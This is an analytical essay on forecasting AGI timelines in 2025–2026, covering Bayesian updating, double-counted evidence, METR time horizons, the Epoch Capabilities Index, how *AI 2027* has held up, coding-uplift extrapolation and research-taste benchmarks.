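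Superforecasters update their forecasts often and in small steps. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world politics. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, against 2.0 for the main sample, and their average change was 11 percentage points, against 20 for the main sample. Starting from 50%, an 11-point change corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.6, and a 20-point change to about 2.3. People who re-entered their old forecast unchanged tended to be less accurate.

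Forecasters would become less accurate if they simply shrank their revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the results with every change 30% smaller, accuracy fell. Making the changes 20–30% larger improved accuracy very slightly, and 65% of participants would have finished with better scores if they had made larger changes. The people who made small changes did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction. An hour of training, which included how to find base rates, also led people to make smaller changes and more accurate forecasts.

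Augenblick and Rabin applied their own test to forecasts from the same research project and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Both this result and the finding that most people should have moved their forecasts further can be true, because a forecast can change too much from week to week and still end up too close to where it began.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AGI forecasts. Half of the tournament's questions were open for less than about three months, so forecasters got plenty of feedback, whereas nobody has had any on an AGI forecast for 2035. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that small updates may not indicate skill in fields such as drug trials, where information arrives in a few large pieces. METR's November report on the pace of work inside Anthropic may have been one of those large pieces. If so, it would be a mistake for a forecaster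 to move by only two points because superforecasters make small updates.

### Counting the same evidence twice

We can multiply the Bayes factors of two pieces of evidence when they are independent, but evidence about AI rarely is. Suppose useful AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) have a 60% chance of appearing this year if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 30% chance if it isn't, so their appearance has a Bayes factor of 2. Suppose too that AI companies' revenue has an 80% chance of booming if useful agents appear and a 10% chance if they don't, regardless of when AGI arrives. Once we have updated on the agents' appearance, a revenue boom should not change our forecast any further.

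Taken alone, a revenue boom has a 52% chance in the early-AGI world and a 31% chance in the other, a factor of about 1.7. A forecaster who starts at 30% and applies both this factor and the one for useful agents ends up at 59%. That is too high, because the boom is informative only as a sign that useful agents exist. Once the forecaster knows they exist, the boom is equally likely in both worlds, so its factor is 1 and the correct forecast is 46%.

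When models from several companies succeed at the same kind of problem, each later success is weaker evidence for changing a forecast than an independent discovery would be. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt says that three or four models can solve mathematics problems reasonably well, but that they tend to solve the same problems and that their approaches vary much less than those of human mathematicians.

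### Counting successes and not failures

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture about the unit distance problem. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing power it spent on other open problems to get this one success. That could greatly affect how much the result should change a forecast. Suppose a model solves 2% of such problems in a world where AGI is near and 1% in a world where it isn't. If OpenAI tried one problem and solved it, the Bayes factor is 2. If it tried 500, at least one success was almost certain in both worlds, so learning that there was at least one gives a Bayes factor of about 1.01. Learning that there was *only* one would be strong evidence that AGI isn't near, because we'd expect ten successes if it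 were near and five if it weren't.

Failures sometimes get attention too. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* describes an earlier, unsuccessful attempt in which a team at Anthropic told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who counts the later proof as evidence should also count this failure, although a failure that nearly everyone expected has a Bayes factor close to 1.

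A company can also select its evidence by choosing which cases to test. Anthropic reported that in 64% of cases, its Claude Mythos model proposed a better research direction than the one its staff had taken. Wiblin notes that the test used cases in which the researchers already thought they had gone the wrong way. When they thought they had chosen well, the model's proposal was better 20% of the time.

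### Following the mood

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin was finishing a video on why forecasts of AGI were moving later when opinion reversed, and he calls the video perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

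Opinion changed direction much more than the measurements did. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and it kept rising at that rate while opinion turned pessimistic and then recovered. According to Wiblin, GPT-5 was on that trend, though the public thought it was a flop. Forecasters who had built even faster progress into their forecasts had a good reason in 2025 to push them later. Someone who moved their forecast later because others were pessimistic, and then back when others became optimistic, learned very little and followed the same path as the 50%, 35%, 50% part of the invented series above.

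Other people's opinions can be evidence if they know something we don't. But a hundred programmers impressed by one new tool are mostly reporting the same fact about it.

### A public example

Wiblin recorded the episode on July 3, 2026, and ended it with an unusually explicit list of what had changed his mind that year. The table's last column, which gives each item's overlap with the others, is not his.

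| Evidence | Wiblin's verdict | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Very useful AI agents arrived about a year earlier than he expected | Sooner | Probably the cause of much of the next two items |
| AI companies' revenue grew faster than he expected | Sooner | Largely a result of useful agents |
| Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research | Sooner | The same kind of agents, used by Anthropic's staff |
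| Anthropic's Mythos model put capabilities three months ahead of schedule | Sooner | Explains part of the research item |
| Getting AI to think for longer costs less than he had believed | Sooner | Mostly separate |
| AI produced an original result in mathematics | Ambiguous | Partly separate |
| Task length kept doubling every four months | On trend | He already expected it |
| AI is still bad at messy real-world tasks | Later | Mostly separate |

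The first four items are far from independent. Businesses were paying for agents that could do real work, and the price of renting an old Nvidia chip had risen 50% since the agents took off in December. Anthropic's evidence that its research had sped up included Claude writing 80% of its code and Claude's success rate on difficult open-ended programming tasks rising from 10% to about 75% in nine months. Wiblin thinks most of that rise came from switching to Mythos, so a forecaster who counts both the rise and the model counts some of the same progress twice. Both items also come from Anthropic, which used its own version of the capabilities index for the measurement that put Mythos ahead of schedule.

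By the time Wiblin made his list, Mythos already seemed less significant than it had at first. The model had seemed to represent six months of progress in three, a pace that would have halved the time to AGI if it had continued. Over the next two months, however, progress appeared to return to its old rate. Wiblin favors the explanation that Mythos was just a much larger model, and that similar jumps will come every year or two when companies train a new largest model. He therefore counted it as a gain of three months rather than a permanent change of pace.

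The item about cost is the most independent of the five, but it corrects an earlier argument. In January, Wiblin had argued that AI was getting better largely by thinking longer about each question, and might eventually cost more than human workers. Redwood Research then found that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of the human cost as the tasks got longer. This removed one of Wiblin's reasons for expecting later dates, so it justifies changing a forecast only for people who had accepted that reason.

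Wiblin's one piece of evidence for later AGI comes from experiments such as a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, which the company Andon Labs put under AI management. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Wiblin says he would take a profit as a really big sign that AGI was close. By conservation of expected evidence, the losses must then make him at least a little less confident that it is. If he had put the probability at 30%, and saw a 5% chance of a profit that would raise it to 60%, the losses should have lowered it only to 28.4%. Wiblin calls the evidence from messy tasks perhaps his only major negative update of the year, which makes sense only if he had expected AI to be noticeably better at such work by now.

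The ambiguous item, on mathematics, went out of date fastest. In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in the field. A run of new results followed that summer, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes the reactions to them as binary.

On balance, Wiblin's timeline to AGI shortened by about one year. A hypothetical forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 and an 8% chance of arriving in 2036 would raise the first figure to 38% by moving every date a year earlier, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1.4. If the five items favoring an earlier date were independent and each had a modest Bayes factor of 1.3, their combined factor would be 3.7, enough to raise 30% to 61%. Wiblin doesn't describe doing any such calculation, but a one-year shift is about right if the five items provide roughly as much evidence as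 two independent ones and the café counts somewhat against an earlier date.

The same discount applies to METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic was making progress, because it concerns the speedup that Anthropic had already described by July. A forecaster who had counted Anthropic's own account should add only METR's newer data and its outside judgment of the speedup's size.

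## Has AI advanced faster than forecasters expected?

Several groups published numerical forecasts for AI's progress during 2025 and 2026, so we can compare their predictions with what happened. Many of these forecasts used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The benchmark measure that AGI timelines use most is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

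### How METR measures time horizons

In the first half of 2026, METR tested AI models on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

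Next, METR fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where t is the time the task takes a person and p is the model's chance of completing it. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 0.8.

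A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.4. The curve then gives the model a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 20-hour task.

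A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

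| Model | When METR reported it | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at the time | March 2025 | About 1 hour | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours or more | 3 hours 6 minutes |
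| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | |

By May, METR was running out of difficult tasks and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it built a harder set of tasks. On this set, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and METR now estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

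The rate calculated directly from the table is slower. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, and going from 16 hours in May to 27 in November looks slower still. But METR changed the tasks in between, and a trend fitted through many models needn't pass through the first and last of them. So the table can show roughly how much AI has improved, but not whether progress slowed over the summer.

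### How far to trust the horizons

The individual figures are very imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A January note by one of the method's main authors (METR, 2026) says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

One reason is that METR lacks good data on how long many of the tasks take humans. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it had to use an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring new models. When METR expanded the set in January 2026, only 5 of 31 long tasks had measured human times (METR, 2026).

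The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

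A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises as the time people need goes from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it matters little for the growth since 2025, because the relationship between difficulty and human time is close to a straight line for longer tasks.

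The horizons also apply only to certain kinds of work. METR's January note puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require using a computer by sight, and at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even in software, the test tasks are tidier than most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research would then be perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure, though this horizon is also rising quickly.

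METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Does a broader index show acceleration?

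The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results on about 40 benchmarks into something like a chess rating. Each model gets an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and Epoch AI chooses the values that best explain all the results together. This lets us compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, if other models were tested on both. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 165 doesn't mean 10% better than 150. We can still compare how many points models gain per year.

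The ECI did accelerate, but in 2024. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best score rose by 90% that April, and that METR's horizons accelerated by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four data sets and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. For the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, the best fit was two straight lines (on a logarithmic scale for METR), one for older models and one two to three times steeper for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth data set, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, showed no acceleration.

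The three that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Forecasters in early 2026 could already have known about the 2024 acceleration. The new question that spring was whether Claude Mythos Preview marked another one. Epoch AI calculated that it was about seven months ahead of trend on cybersecurity benchmarks. The evidence on general ability was more disputed. Naam calculated that Mythos was well above the trend for Anthropic's models but not above the trend for all companies' models, because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and was now narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that this analysis meant much, as Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3*.

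Later public releases seem to continue the old trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which was out by September 2026, scored 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase from Gemini 3 Pro to Astra was 12 points in about ten months, or 14 points a year. The rate was 17 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale, which came out about 14 months apart. The recent rate isn't a new acceleration, and because each score is uncertain by a few points, I wouldn't call it a slowdown either.

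Results from models that Anthropic hasn't released, however, suggest that progress has sped up. METR's November report on the company, quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. Still, the figure covers a single company that started from behind, the index is made up mostly of private benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence that the best AI in the world is improving twice as fast as before.

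### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, about where AI would be at the end of the year. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Respondents were mainly junior and had very early timelines, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what happened.

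| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
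| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, too low on cybersecurity and slightly too high on SWE-Bench Verified. In its review, Epoch AI advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of the SWE-Bench result. The forecasters had argued that programming suits reasoning models, that companies work hard to raise this particular score, and that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and thinks the shortfall might just be chance.

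That advice is sensible for a seven-point miss on one benchmark, but not for revenue, which was almost double the forecast. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would at most triple in a year, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. It actually grew 4.8-fold. The respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone, and they still badly underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

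They also underestimated the danger from AI related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for this category from medium to high, and it did.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups ended up about equally accurate. The benchmark results of 2025 therefore gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's dates. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things can expect scores to rise quickly and still believe AGI is decades away.

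### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was too cautious about time horizons. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. The median was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast and nearly matched the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

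The panel's mistaken median forecast matches the old trend, whether or not the panelists deliberately extended it. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's estimate for the years before 2025. Doubling every four months, the recent trend, would have given about 6.4 hours.

On METR's original tasks, 3 hours 6 minutes remains the record, because METR stopped adding models to that chart after Mythos Preview. The panel's forecast looks nearly perfect against the chart only because newer models are missing from it. Estimates based on the ECI put the current figure much higher, at roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google. Naam compares these estimates with data on real work inside the companies, where the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates are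 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The panel was forecasting the benchmark rather than real work, so its median was probably about half the true benchmark figure or less.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a more accurate forecast but later abandoned it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the January forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that the year-end horizon would be more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anybody could still measure it. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January forecast.

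The comparison isn't quite fair, since the tasks are new and the figure leaves out unreleased models. Still, Cotra seems to have overreacted to one noisy measurement. The post gave a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

Others expected the pace to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which was METR's estimate in November. The slowdown could still come in 2027.

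### How *AI 2027* has held up

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with enough dates and quantities that people can check it against events. In August 2026 the group estimated that actual progress was roughly 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, the 16 months since publication would have brought as much progress as the scenario's first 12 months, which would put the world about four months behind.

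The group said its biggest predictive error was about public attention. AI was much less prominent in surveys than the forecasters expected, though they wonder whether they chose a poor measure. The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public attention. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened, and the leading American company is better protected against hackers and disgruntled employees than its real counterparts are.

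Some of its technical predictions were also too fast. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a page on the forum LessWrong, noted that one of the scenario's growth curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 27 minutes. Another commenter noted that the scenario had the best SWE-Bench score rising from about 64% at publication to 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual score was 75%, so the gain was about half what the scenario predicted. The August 2026 grading leaves out the scenario's benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which probably makes the overall pace look a little better.

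Reality lagged furthest behind the pace of *AI 2027* on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, partly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Three months later, METR reported on the speedup at Anthropic, which Zvi judged to be several months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, what had been the scenario's weakest technical prediction turned out to be too cautious, and the AI Futures Project had good reason to bring its dates forward.

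This result also surprised the specialists. According to Zvi, METR's own team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

How much benchmark results surprised forecasters depended mostly on the rate of progress they had assumed. The expert panel's median forecast matched the trend of earlier years and was too low, while *AI 2027* predicted that the trend would steepen quickly and was too high. The forecasts of the AI Digest's respondents fell between the two and were mostly close. Revenue and the speed of research inside Anthropic surprised even people who expected fast progress, and are better reasons than benchmark results for those people to change their AGI dates.

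## Can the measured trends be extended to AGI?

Nobody knows what time horizon or benchmark score an AGI would have, so a forecaster can't get an arrival date just by extending one of those trends. The AI Futures Project deals with this by forecasting in two stages. It first extends a trend to the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. It then estimates how long it would take to go from there to AGI, with AI doing more and more of the research.

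### Extending the trend in coding uplift

Engineers with a coding uplift of 2x can use AI to finish their programming in half the time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. Rises from 1.1x to 1.2x and from 2x to 3x therefore both count as a doubling of AI's contribution.

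The calculation needs the present uplift, the doubling time and the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates for these were 2x, five months and 20x. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which gives

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

and puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

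| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 4.2 | Early 2030 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 2.7 | Mid-2027 |

Most of these values have some evidence behind them. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x in an April 2026 survey. The full version of the AI Futures Project's model gives 32x as the median uplift for an Automated Coder. The ten-month doubling time is included only for comparison.

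The uplift needed matters little, since raising it from 20x to 32x pushes the forecast back by less than four months. The doubling time matters much more, and it has the weakest support. It comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because the model used in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both sense that uplift is growing more slowly.

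The forecasters reasonably point out that employees probably exaggerate, but that this wouldn't shorten the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was growing. Some of the twelvefold growth could also come from differences in who answered the surveys and how the answers were averaged. The 1.25x is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a different survey.

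Two surveys also can't show that the growth is exponential. On Kokotajlo's inputs, uplift rose from 1.5x to 2x in the five months before August. If it kept rising linearly, by 0.5x every five months, it would reach 20x in 2041.

Uplift may grow faster than linearly because it depends on how much work AI leaves for people. If AI did half of an engineer's work instantly, the engineer would finish in half the time, an uplift of 2x. If it did three quarters, the uplift would be 4x, and at 95% it would be 20x. Uplift doubles each time AI halves the remaining work, so if AI does this at regular intervals, uplift grows exponentially. But if AI could never do the last 10% of the work, uplift would level off at 10x, however fast it had grown before. The full model assumes that AI eventually learns to do every coding task, which rules out such a limit. That assumption may well be true, but the growth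 from 1.25x to 4x is weak evidence for it, since AI presumably took over the easier tasks first.

### What the time-horizon and revenue methods add

The AI Futures Project's older method estimates the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then forecasts when AI will reach it. The group now admits that it isn't clear what the required horizon is, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one. That change alone brought the milestone more than one and a half doublings closer, independent of any improvement in AI.

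The time-horizon method also depends heavily on whether each doubling is easier than the last. It might be, because somebody who can manage a one-year project probably doesn't need many new skills to manage a two-year one. A reader of the blogger titotal removed the assumption that doublings get easier from the December 2025 version of the model, so that horizons grew exponentially with effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms). With that change, the model's forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was 2042.

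The revenue method uses the leading AI developer's annualized revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. They expect revenue growth to slow from its recent tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold. Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift, but it also rises when a company raises its profit margins or uses more of its chips to serve customers, and neither change brings automated coding closer.

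In August, all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results beforehand, so he was struck that the methods agreed "independently", and he became somewhat more confident.

The agreement between the three methods is some evidence, because they use different data, and revenue figures that pointed to 2040 would have been a reason for doubt. But it isn't independent confirmation, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing the uplift inputs. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the level of ability that an Automated Coder needs. The full model converts that level into a date using the same projection of computing power and algorithms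 each time, so a mistake in the projection would move all three dates in the same direction.

The forecasters themselves adjust the model's output. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Halstead also lowered the model's nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Lifland moved the dates later too, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

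By November, the August inputs looked conservative. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic 1.7-fold, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. Because coding is only one part of AI research, an overall speedup of that size probably required a coding uplift well above 2x, unless AI was helping about as much with everything else.

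Anthropic's staff thought the coding uplift was higher. Those using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If 12x were the true coding uplift in October, Kokotajlo's doubling time would put the Automated Coder in about February 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence, because they were given with little effort in informal polls and because one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. METR says a controlled experiment, with the same researchers working with and without AI, would be extremely informative but hard to organize, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces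 a new metric*.

### From automated coding to AGI

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI research project takes ten weeks: four of coding, two of deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and four of waiting for experiments to run. An Automated Coder that works 20 times as fast cuts the coding to about a day. The project still takes 6.2 weeks, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast.

If AI also makes the thinking 20 times as fast, the project takes 4.3 weeks, a speedup of 2.3. Nearly all the remaining time goes to running experiments, and faster thinking can't shorten those. The company can buy more chips to finish the experiments sooner, but chips are expensive and its competitors want them too. It can also choose better experiments and run fewer of them. If that halves the number of experiments, the project takes 2.3 weeks and the speedup rises to 4.3.

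AI researchers call this skill "research taste", which includes picking problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that taste matters so much because it lets researchers learn more from scarce computing power. It quotes a warning from *AI 2027* that limits on hardware would bring sharply diminishing returns without better choice of experiments. In Zvi's account, much of the discussion of the November forecasts treats taste as the main thing people still contribute.

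### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill directly. It gave AI models eight new research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could only describe experiments in words and interpret the results. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so a model couldn't do well just by programming better. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total, whichever came first.

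Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field. The experts then worked under the same limits, with the same coding AI, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn judged the models against the best attempt.

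The main score compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multipliers have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The recent doubling time has a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months and is based on models from a period of less than a year.

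The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration. Relative to the experts' results, it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, or risen by about 15% every three months. Both trends can be right because research often brings large gains early and small ones later. Suppose an expert achieves 90% of the final result in the first 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model whose results are 11% better at every point will match the expert's final result in 20 hours, so its multiplier will be 2x.

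Which trend matters more for AGI depends on what limits research. A company short of computing power would benefit greatly from reaching the same answers with half the experiments. If it needs an idea that its researchers would never have had, however long they worked, the quality of the best result is the better guide, and that quality is improving steadily.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their numbers into the AI Futures Project's model. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the probability that better taste alone would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the fast trend continues and that taste on these problems is the same as taste in frontier research. They deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, and 40 hours on one chip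 is far less computing than AI companies use in their experiments.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a kind of judgment that is harder to check. It asked models which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs, against an estimated 77% for other humans. Guessing would match the researchers on about 46 pairs. The results are only roughly comparable with TasteVal's, because *TASTE* scored the models against experts' preferences, and experts can be wrong about which project will work. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that skill at choosing quick experiments extends to choosing a research program.

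### Will the speedup feed on itself?

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. This loop accelerates if each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

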